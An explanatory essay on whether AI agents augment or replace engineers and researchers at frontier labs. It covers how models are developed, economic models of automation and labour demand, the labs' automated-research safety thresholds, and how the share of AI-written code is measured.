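# Whether AI assists or replaces engineers and researchers at frontier AI labs

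## The work of a frontier lab and how AI entered it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their engineers and researchers have used AI in their own work for several years, at first for small pieces of code. They now hand much of their programming, and a growing part of their research, to agents. These are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, running code and using tools, with little or no human input. People inside and outside the labs disagree about how this affects staff. AI may make each engineer or researcher more productive, and so at least as worth employing as before. It may also do work that the lab would otherwise pay a person to do. The effect may differ between jobs, and depends largely on what each job consists of.

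Outsiders know this work mainly through job postings, interviews and the labs' own reports. The reports warrant some caution because they describe the usefulness of tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

### From an idea to a training run

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. A summary by Envisioning gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

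One example of a change to a model involves attention, the mechanism through which a language model relates each word in a text to the words before it. Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts. A researcher might suspect that a "sparse" version, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, would work nearly as well with much less computation.

Someone first has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. Sholto Douglas, then working on Google's Gemini models, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that ideas are plentiful. Many researchers keep long lists of them, and the hard part is choosing the right ones with very imperfect information. That choice is the core of a research scientist's job. OpenAI's *Research Scientist* posting calls for people who can choose important problems and carry out long projects on their own. Managers also help make the choice. The manager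 in Anthropic's *Research Manager, Tokens* posting sets priorities for a team that studies training data, runs its daily work and coaches its members. In another Anthropic posting, the manager and a research lead decide direction, planning and hiring together.

Researchers then design an experiment. Trying every idea on a full-sized model would cost far too much, so they test on small ones. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes this procedure in unusual detail for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). SmolLM3 is far from the frontier, but the same logic applies to frontier models. The team started from a baseline, a design already known to work, and changed one thing at a time so that it could tell which changes mattered. Its standard test model had 1 billion parameters and took about a day and a half to train on eight processors.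 When a change to attention also changed the model's size, the team adjusted other settings to keep the comparison fair.

Then someone writes the code, which is slow work. This is often a research engineer, whose job combines research and engineering. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how they spent their time. They seemed to spend little of it forming hypotheses and a great deal coding and debugging. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. The new version must also run fast on real chips, or it saves nothing. Performance engineers work on this. Anthropic's *Performance Engineer* posting lists projects such as writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run directly on the processors.

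To run the test, the research engineer sends it to a cluster, a large set of connected machines that infrastructure engineers build and maintain. Anthropic's *Senior Software Engineer, Infrastructure* posting describes a role leading the construction of clusters of thousands to hundreds of thousands of machines. People also have to watch a large training run. The role in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* posting includes on-call duty on evenings and weekends around a launch. When something goes wrong, the fault can lie anywhere from the hardware and the network to the mathematics of the training.

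Debugging is easiest when a run crashes. One of Owen's interviewees thought the worst case was code that throws no error but produces wrong numbers. If sparse attention scores badly, either the idea or the implementation may be at fault, and the researcher has to work out which before dropping the idea.

A good score can also mislead. Researchers usually look first at the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia will have a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict, even if the model is no more capable. So researchers also test models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Douglas said that changes that help a small model sometimes hurt a large one. Hugging Face rules out changes that fail at small scale, but treats successes there as provisional.

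The last step is to decide whether to include the change in the next big training run. Hugging Face's rule was to adopt a change only if tests showed that it improved performance, or brought some other benefit, such as speed, without losing too much performance. Sparse attention would have to meet the second condition. An adopted change becomes part of the baseline against which the team tests the next idea. Hugging Face ran more than 100 such tests for SmolLM3. Together with debugging, they used 161,280 processor-hours, more than half of the 276,480 that the final run took. Such decisions commit far more computing power at a frontier lab, and Epoch AI classes deciding whether to scale up a training recipe among the tasks that need "taste", the ability to tell which problems and results are worth pursuing.

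### Pull requests, review and merged code

Several of the measures that labs publish count code at a particular stage of development. A codebase is the shared code that a company's staff build on, including the programs that train models and those that serve them to customers. Engineers normally do not edit the shared copy directly. To fix a fault, for example, an engineer makes the change in a separate copy and opens a pull request, which proposes the change and shows exactly which lines would differ. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, asks for corrections, and approves or rejects it. After approval, the engineer merges the change, adding it to the shared code that everyone else builds on. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, itself a version of the company's Claude model, now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged.

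A lot of research code is never merged. The test version of sparse attention may be a rough script that its author throws away after the test. Douglas had heard that Alec Radford, who did much of OpenAI's pioneering work, mostly worked in a notebook (a document for running code piece by piece) while someone else turned the results into production code. Figures for merged code therefore leave out part of what researchers write. Anthropic's estimates of how much code Claude writes are higher when they include scripts and experimental code.

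### Junior and senior staff

Anthropic's essay uses three example requests to show how work shifts with experience from mostly carrying out tasks that others specify to mostly choosing approaches and goals. A new engineer fixes a broken export button. A more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

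Engineers do not sit below researchers in this hierarchy. A senior infrastructure engineer at Anthropic sets technical strategy and mentors others. The company has advertised base pay of up to $850,000 for performance engineers and up to $560,000 for the manager of its training-data researchers. The two kinds of work also overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* is a single posting for both titles, open to anyone along the "researcher/engineer spectrum". The team that trains the company's production models looks for people who would like to split their time about evenly between research and engineering.

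Coding and debugging remained a core part of the job for everyone Owen interviewed, even those who had taken on planning and management. So in 2024, an AI that could only write code would already have affected the daily work of senior researchers.

### Three stages of AI tools

Until about 2024, engineers and researchers at the labs used AI for code completion and chat. Completion tools suggested the next few lines as the engineer typed. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes them as allowing quick generation of short snippets. With a chatbot, the engineer described a problem and then did everything between one answer and the next, copying the code into an editor, running it, and coming back with the error message. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that Claude could write only small modules in the company's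 codebase.

Coding agents changed this in 2025. Anthropic released an early version of its agent, Claude Code, that February. Given a bug report, for example, such an agent searches the codebase, edits the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) examined usage by the company's own staff and found that the agent typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, debugging was the most common daily use, at 55% of respondents, followed by having Claude explain existing code. Staff mostly kept high-level design for themselves.

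In 2026 the agents began to run for hours and work in parallel, with some assigning work to others. Anthropic's essay gives an example of the debugging step above. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such a job normally takes two to three days. This is a single incident that the company chose, but it shows what staff now try to hand over. In a research project in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a group of agents then proposed and tested their own hypotheses for a combined 800 hours, sharing findings as they went.

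AI use has spread well beyond the labs. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

The most common measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic's essay, this length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for the best Claude model a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. METR could say only that it was "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, because it was running out of long enough tasks.

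Current models can do most of the middle of the sequence above: they can write the code, run the test, find the bug, and improve the result against a fixed target. Anthropic gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. Whether models can do the two ends of the sequence is less settled. OpenAI has a team that aims to automate the company's own research, and the duties in OpenAI's 2026 posting *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* include designing tests of research judgement and hypothesis generation, and training models in abilities they still lack. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding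 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed publicly reporting how much AI research is done by AI.

In 2024, only two of Owen's eight interviewees predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. In 2026, an Anthropic employee described the work in nearly those terms, saying that humans had the ideas and the models implemented and tested them.

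### Why forecasters care

Unlike most jobs that AI might take over, engineering and research at frontier labs affect how fast AI improves. Skilled researchers are scarce and take years to train, which limits how many people can work on the next model. If AI could do their whole job, a lab could add researchers by running more copies of a model. The copies would help build a better model, which would be a better researcher, and the cycle would repeat. Forecasters call the possible result an intelligence explosion. Progress would then depend on computing power and how efficiently the labs used it, rather than on the supply of people.

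AI that only assists would have a weaker effect. Research would go faster, perhaps much faster, but a person would still have to choose each project and judge its outcome, and the number of people who can do this is limited. Anthropic's essay cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

Even full replacement of engineers might affect progress less than it appears. Douglas argued in 2024 that the Gemini team was shorter of computing power and taste than of engineering labour, since Google could otherwise have moved thousands of its own software engineers onto the project. In the same conversation, Bricken said that his own team, which studied the inner workings of models, was held back by a shortage of good engineers. The effect on progress therefore depends on which staff AI replaces and on what was scarce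 to begin with.

Forecasters have mostly had to estimate AI's progress toward automating this work indirectly, by extending trends in computing power or in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR. Epoch AI made its list of tasks to assess that progress more directly. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, through 2, where AI helps but a human drives and reviews everything, to 5, where AI does the task alone. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, and nobody knows which tasks would have to reach 5 to cause runaway progress. Some might never need to. For example, human researchers write memos to keep one another informed, but a lab staffed by AI might not need them.

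## Augmentation and replacement defined

A job contains many tasks, so AI can replace people at a task without replacing them in their jobs. A task that reaches 5 on Epoch AI's scale no longer needs a person, but the people who used to do it may still be worth employing because the lab may want more of their other tasks done.

In a single task, AI replaces people when it does work they used to do and they spend less time on it. It augments them when they still do the task but get more done per hour. An agent that traces a crash overnight replaces the engineer for that debugging. If the agent only explains unfamiliar code, and the engineer then finds the fault sooner, it augments the engineer.

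Whether AI augments or replaces people in a job depends on how much of their labour the employer wants at a given salary. AI augments them if it makes each of them more productive and the employer wants at least as much of their labour as before. It replaces them if it does work that staff did, or that the employer would have hired someone to do, and the employer wants less of their labour than before.

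AI can replace people in a task and still raise the demand for them in their job. Suppose an engineer spends half of each week debugging and half building new tools. If agents take over all the debugging, the engineer can build twice as many tools for the same salary. The same work by agents can then lead the lab to want more engineers or fewer, depending on how many tools it needs. If it has a long list of tools it wants, it will want more engineers, because each one now builds more for the same pay. If it needs only as many tools as before, it can manage with half the engineers.

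It is harder to tell whether AI has replaced people a lab would otherwise have hired. If a lab grows from 100 engineers to 150 but would have grown to 200 without agents, AI has replaced 50 hires even though headcount rose. The right comparison is with an imaginary lab that has the same products and customers, but whose staff cannot use AI. Replacement of this kind is especially hard to detect at frontier labs because they grow by selling the same tools that their staff use, so a rising headcount at Anthropic or OpenAI is consistent with either augmentation or replacement.

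For a whole workforce, the definitions apply to total demand for labour, which can hide differences between groups. A lab that wants 30 more seniors and 50 fewer juniors is replacing labour overall while augmenting its seniors. Lower demand can also appear in pay before it appears in headcount. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for the US government, warns that people may keep their jobs while the pay, security and quality of the work get worse. It also says that firms can choose between using AI to produce the same output with fewer people and using it to produce more with the same number. It urges them to decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up, so that they do not cut staff by default. But a firm's choice depends heavily on whether it has a use for more output.

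### The task-based model

Many economists who study automation start from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who explained it for a wide audience in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats production as a list of tasks, while simpler models assume that technology makes every worker more productive. The employer assigns each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation means that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

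In the simplest version, each task takes a fixed share of total spending. The labour an employer wants is then

L = sY / w

where Y is the value of everything the firm produces, s is the share of that value that comes from tasks people do, and w is the wage. Automation affects s and Y in three ways.

If a lab's work consists of ten equally important tasks and people do nine of them, s is 0.9. If agents then take over three of those nine, s falls to 0.6, and the lab would want a third less labour if nothing else changed. This is the *displacement effect*. But the lab switched to agents because they were cheaper, so it can produce more with the same budget, and Y rises. This is the *productivity effect*. Y would have to rise by 50% to restore the original demand for labour.

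The third effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*, comes from new tasks. Somebody has to write specifications for the agents, build tests for them and check what they produce. OpenAI's job posting for people to automate its own research describes duties that would make little sense without agents. If new tasks of this kind brought s back up to 0.75, Y would need to rise by only 20% to restore the demand for labour. This effect is not guaranteed, because agents may take the new tasks too. Anthropic's automated reviewer already does some of the checking.

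In the model, displacement depends only on whether AI takes over a task, while the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper AI makes it. An agent that is barely cheaper than an engineer therefore displaces the engineer from the whole task but adds almost nothing to productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies. As long as people keep some of the tasks, a highly capable agent can be better for staff than a mediocre one.

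### How many engineers a lab wants

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much more engineering a lab would use if engineering were cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, here called e. A 1% fall in price leads buyers to want about 1% more if e is 1, and about 0.5% more if e is 0.5. Nobody sells engineering inside a lab, so "price" here means what the lab pays to get one more unit of it.

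Suppose each engineer produces one unit of output a year without AI and A units with it. A is the uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies an engineer's output.

1. Without AI, a unit of engineering costs one salary, w. With AI it costs w/A.
2. The price has fallen by a factor of A, so the lab wants A^e times as much engineering.
3. Each engineer now produces A times as much, so the number of engineers the lab wants changes by A^e / A, which is A^(e−1).

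For a lab with 100 engineers and an uplift of 4, this gives very different results depending on e:

| Elasticity (e) | Engineering the lab wants | Engineers the lab wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 50 |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 8 times as much | 200 |

A larger uplift reduces the number of engineers a lab wants if e is below 1, and increases it if e is above 1. A lab's report of a fourfold uplift is therefore not enough to tell whether it will want more staff or fewer.

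The value of e at a frontier lab is unclear. Sholto Douglas's remark that researchers keep long lists of untried ideas suggests it is high, but he also said that the Gemini team was shorter of computing power than of engineering labour, which suggests it is low. More engineering does not provide the computing power a lab needs to test each extra idea (experiment compute). The value probably differs between teams too. It may be close to zero for a group that keeps a cluster running, because the group has little more to do once the machines work.

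The formula's most important assumption is that AI costs nothing. If the lab instead spends as much on agents for each engineer as it pays the engineer, a unit of engineering costs half what it used to, rather than a quarter. The three answers in the table then become 35, 50 and 71. The lab wants fewer engineers in every case, and would want more only if e exceeded 2.

The formula also assumes that the lab can hire as many engineers as it likes at the current salary. If good engineers are scarce, higher demand will raise their pay more than their number. The formula further assumes that all engineers are identical and that AI multiplies everything they do by the same amount. It holds the elasticity constant while the price falls by three quarters, a much larger change than economists usually have data for. Finally, it assumes that nothing else about the lab changes, although a rival's new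 model might make the lab want more engineering at any price.

### Juniors and seniors

The result changes a lot if engineers are not all alike. Suppose a lab has 20 seniors and 80 juniors, and each senior specifies and checks the work of four juniors. A senior earns twice as much as a junior, so a team costs six junior salaries. Agents then become able to do each junior's work for a tenth of a junior's pay. A senior with agents now costs 2.4 junior salaries and produces as much as the old team did.

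The cost of the work has fallen by a factor of 2.5. With e = 1, the lab wants 2.5 times as much work, which takes 50 seniors and no juniors. Even with e = 0.5, it wants about 32 seniors, up from 20. Economists would call agents a *substitute* for juniors, because cheaper agents reduce demand for them, and a *complement* to seniors, because cheaper agents increase demand for them. The lab now wants at most half as many people as before, though this would look like a clear case of augmentation to anyone who counted only the seniors.

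The seniors do well in this example because agents need as much direction as juniors did. Suppose agents improve until a senior can direct four times as much work. The lab then wants about 33 seniors if e = 1, still more than it started with, and about 13 if e = 0.5. Once AI multiplies the seniors' own output, their numbers also depend on how much more work the lab can use.

AI could also have the opposite effect. If an agent supplies the knowledge that a junior lacks, the junior might do a senior's work for half the pay. Anthropic's framework lists "raising the capability of less-experienced workers" as one way firms could use AI. The company's own economist, Peter McCrory, found that people with more expertise in a field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar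 bloodbath*). That pattern fits the first example better, but it is evidence about Claude's users in general, not about frontier labs.

The example also leaves out that juniors become seniors over time. A lab that hired no juniors would eventually have to find its seniors elsewhere.

### When AI does 90% of the job

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both that AI will multiply what workers produce and that it may put many of them out of work permanently. His arguments are about work in general, but they also apply to lab staff.

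According to Lichtenberg, Amodei argued in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. For example, if agents do nine days' worth of a ten-day project, an engineer can do the rest in one day and finish ten such projects in the time one used to take. Lichtenberg connects this with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for the cheaper power.

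In the terms above, A is 10. The remaining 10% fills everyone's time only if the lab wants at least ten times as many finished projects, which means that e must be at least 1. A lab with 100 engineers would want 32 if e were 0.5 and 316 if e were 1.5. Amodei's argument is right about productivity, but its conclusion about jobs also requires e to be at least 1.

The case for lasting job loss rests on the view that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans", as Amodei called it in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that it would displace people, starting with the least skilled, and might leave a lasting underclass with very low pay or no work. He returned to this view in June 2026, a month after making the 90% argument, saying that large and enduring job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic's framework, from the same month, distinguishes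 a temporary shock, after which the labour market recovers, from an enduring restructuring, in which employers persistently want much less human labour. Retraining helps in a temporary shock because people can move to other work, but it may not be enough if AI can do that work too.

The two arguments differ over whether people will always do some part of the work better or more cheaply than AI. If they will, and e is above 1, further automation is good for staff however small their remaining share of the work. An engineer who does only 1% of each project can finish a hundred times as many projects as one who does all the work, and is worth even more to the lab than one who does 10%. Once AI does all the work, the formula no longer applies, because the lab can increase its output without engineers. Steadily rising demand for staff as AI takes over more of their work is therefore poor evidence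 that the demand will last.

The speed of automation also matters. Lichtenberg points out that the Jevons effect takes time because people have to change what they do and firms have to find uses for the extra output. Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. If agents take over the remaining tasks faster than people can move into them, the result may look like permanent replacement even if there is always some task left.

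For now, McCrory's data support the multiplier. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of jobs and their tasks. McCrory described AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged" and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, although hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had softened. But the tasks Claude did not handle in mid-2026 are not evidence that it never will, and McCrory accepts that AI that automates innovation itself could lead to something much more drastic. Both men work for the company that sells Claude, and the company benefits when employers believe Claude can do most of a job.

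### Comparative advantage

People could still have work even if AI became better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo used this principle in 1817 to explain why a country that makes everything more efficiently than its neighbour still gains from trading with it.

Suppose an agent can write 100 pieces of code or design 10 experiments with an hour of processor time, and a researcher can write 1 piece of code or design 5 experiments in an hour. The agent is better at both. But the lab gives up 10 pieces of code for each experiment the agent designs, and only a fifth of a piece for each one the researcher designs. The lab gets the most done if the agent writes code and the researcher designs experiments.

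This works only while processor time is scarce. If the lab could run as many agents as it liked for almost nothing, it could get more designs without giving up any code, and the researcher would add very little.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay. In the example, an hour of the researcher's time saves half an hour of processor time, so the lab has no reason to pay more than the price of that half hour. If a processor costs $4 an hour, the researcher's time is worth at most $2 an hour. Few people could live on that, and paying it would be illegal in most places, so the researcher would probably end up without the job. If competition for processors raised their price to $400 an hour, the same researcher could earn up to $200. Pay therefore stays high if computing power remains scarce and valuable relative to what AI can do with it. Pay falls if computing gets cheap, or if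 agents get better at the researcher's own specialty and the price of computing doesn't rise to match. Anthropic cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that includes scenarios in which economic output doubles but wages collapse.

Researchers at frontier labs contribute their time, but they also use the lab's computing cluster. If agents chose better experiments than people did, each experiment a person ran would take up compute that the lab could have used better. That person could then hold back the lab's research more than they advanced it, even if they worked for free. Waiting for people would have a similar effect if it held up agents that work much faster.

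### The labs' own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set thresholds for how much automation of their own research would call for extra safety precautions. These thresholds are the most precise descriptions the two companies have given of AI doing their staff's work, though neither company intended them as statements about employment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for what the company calls AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for automated research, which a model or a trend can meet in either of two ways. The policy no longer includes the best-known part of the October 2024 threshold, a reference to the work of an entry-level researcher.

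| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | There is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of model improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, older | The model can fully automate the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
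| Anthropic, current: substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost |
| Anthropic, current: pace | AI progress is running at double its earlier rate, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automated research or engineering |

None of these conditions depends on how many people the lab wants to employ. A model could pass the entry-level test while Anthropic kept hiring juniors because it had work for both. In the example above, a lab with an uplift of 4 and an elasticity of 0.5 would want only half its engineers, though its AI might be far below OpenAI's Critical level and unable to substitute for Anthropic's research staff.

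A model at OpenAI's High level could both augment the company's researchers and replace future engineers. It would give every researcher an assistant comparable to a mid-career research engineer, whom the company might otherwise have hired. OpenAI requires stronger security at this level.

At the Critical level, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. As an example of the required speed, it gives four weeks for an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman research-scientist". It adds that in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only category of risk without an outside evaluator. The complaint about the definition is fair. Models already beat skilled people by a wide margin at some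 narrow research tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many more such tasks a model would have to do that well to count as a superhuman research-scientist.

OpenAI may soon replace the April 2025 version of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach a Critical level, which was for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement.

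Anthropic's older threshold came closest to the ordinary meaning of replacing someone, because it covered all the work in one recognisable job, that of a junior researcher. In March 2025 the company separated it from a higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress, according to the update log from Anthropic (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the entry-level threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule the threshold out with confidence. The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Two weeks later Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as the latest on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), has no threshold for replacing junior researchers alone.

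The substitution test in the current version covers every research scientist and research engineer at the company. "Competitive" cost means within a factor of five, so a model that cost several times as much as the staff would still count. The test therefore measures whether AI could do the work, even if the company would have little financial reason to replace anyone with it.

The pace test concerns the speed of progress in AI capabilities, which Anthropic distinguishes from the productivity of researchers. In the company's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double speed would bring two such years of progress, or a factor of 81. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily achieve this. Anthropic also specified in July 2026 that steady or slowing progress would not meet the test, even if progress would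 have been far slower without AI. Under that rule, agents could do most of the research at a lab without the test ever being met.

Anthropic has announced that it has crossed the current threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. But Anthropic expected to cross it by meeting the pace test. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, says that the model does not seem close to being able to substitute for all of its research scientists and engineers.

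## The share of code written by AI

A week before its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the code added to its codebase in September 2026. The model could still be far from able to replace the company's research staff, because writing code is only part of their work. Lab executives often cite the share of code written by AI as a sign of how much AI has changed their companies, but they measure it in different ways, and some don't explain how.

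### The claims, from 2025 to 2026

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), does not make clear whose code he meant or how to count it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure. Fortune (2025) described the prediction as being about "all the code produced" and as a threat to thousands of jobs.

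Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, as Anthropic disclosed a year later.

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Google had put the share at about a quarter in October 2024, and it reached half by late 2025, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The word "approved" suggests that Pichai was counting code that had passed review, but he did not explain how Google decides which code AI generated. The figure also covers all of Google, where most programmers do not work on frontier models. It was still the company's latest in October 2026, when EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compared it with surveys of other firms.

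Some of the highest figures describe one person's work. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that Claude had written 100% of his code for more than two months, and that he didn't make even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon also put his share at 100%. Cherny thought the figure for the rest of Anthropic was "pretty much 100%" too, but *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson put it between 70% and 90%. Three months earlier, in NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, Cherny said that Claude Code wrote most of the code but declined to give a percentage, because Anthropic was still working out how to measure it precisely.

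OpenAI's figure of about 80% is the least clear. It comes from remarks by the company's president, Greg Brockman, at an investors' conference on April 30, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) presents it as a statement about OpenAI, but points out that it could mean either that AI writes 80% of the lines or that AI is involved somehow in 80% of the work. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80% Of Code* quotes him as saying that coding agents went from writing 20% of "your code" to writing 80% of it during December, which sounds like a remark about programmers in general. Earlier in April he had used the same two numbers for the proportion of typical engineering tasks that models could do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a detailed account of how agents have changed the company's research, gives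 no share. It describes the amount of code as easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

Anthropic has given the most detailed explanation of how it measures the share of its code written by AI. In May 2026, it attributed more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. The same month, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast that the share was "90%-plus", as TechSpot reported. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates are higher because they also include scripts and experimental code.

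The newest figure is for September 2026, when Claude reportedly wrote more than 90% of the content contributed to Anthropic's codebase. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial news site, takes the figure from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2. Anthropic was trying to sell shares at the time, but investors can sue a company over false statements in such a document, so the figure deserves more trust than a remark on a podcast.

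### What counts as AI-written code

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a new feature, and the agent drafts 900 lines. The engineer rewrites 300 of them, adds 100 more, and merges all 1,000. There are at least three possible answers to what share of the merged code AI wrote.

| Rule | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Lines that the agent drafted: 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Surviving text | Agent's lines that the engineer left alone: 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
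| Assisted changes | Changes in which an agent took part: 1 of 1 | 100% |

None of these rules is wrong, but they measure different things. The first-draft rule leaves out how much of the agent's work the engineer had to redo. The surviving-text rule counts a line as rewritten whether the engineer fixed a serious error or only renamed a variable. Counting assisted changes shows how widely staff use agents, but it shows almost nothing about how much of the work the agents do.

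Companies have used several of these rules. Jacobs describes internal Meta documents that set a target for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in late 2025. Some teams had a different kind of target for the first half of 2026, which was for 65% of engineers to use AI to write more than three quarters of their code. The engineer in the example would meet that standard under the first-draft rule but not under the surviving-text rule. The financial company Chime reported that AI-assisted code rose in four months from 29% to 84% of the code it shipped. A jump that fast is easier to achieve for assistance than for authorship, because a small contribution from AI is enough for a whole change to count as assisted.

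A company also has to decide whether to count unmerged code. If the agent in the example wrote another 1,500 lines of test scripts that the engineer ran once and deleted, counting them would raise its share from 60% to 84%, although the merged feature would be the same. This decision matters a great deal at a lab, where researchers write a lot of code for single experiments.

Measuring the share also requires knowing who wrote each line. An agent can label the changes it makes, but code that an engineer copies from a chatbot carries no label. Anthropic's share was still in the low single digits in early 2025, when its staff already used chatbots, while Google had reported 25% some months before. Missing labels may be part of the reason, and Google may have counted the short completions that engineers accepted as they typed.

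Conventional software generates some lines of code, so Claude's share depends on whether those lines are counted. Suppose that, of 1,000 merged lines, Claude wrote 820, engineers typed 90 and conventional software generated 90. Claude's share is 82% of all the lines, but 90% of those that Claude or a person wrote. Anthropic uses the stricter method, which counts all the lines, and says its tracking misses some of Claude's work.

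Other data from the company suggest that its figure was too low. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If nearly a fifth of that code was not written by Claude, that portion alone would be about one and a half times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers who had handed most of their coding to Claude were probably not typing more than before, so much of that portion was probably also written by Claude or generated automatically.

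A company's average can hide large differences between teams. As of January 2026, Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, at the top of the range that the spokesperson gave for Anthropic as a whole. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) is about Anthropic's filing, but its headline refers to "Claude's code", so a reader could easily confuse the product with the company's whole codebase.

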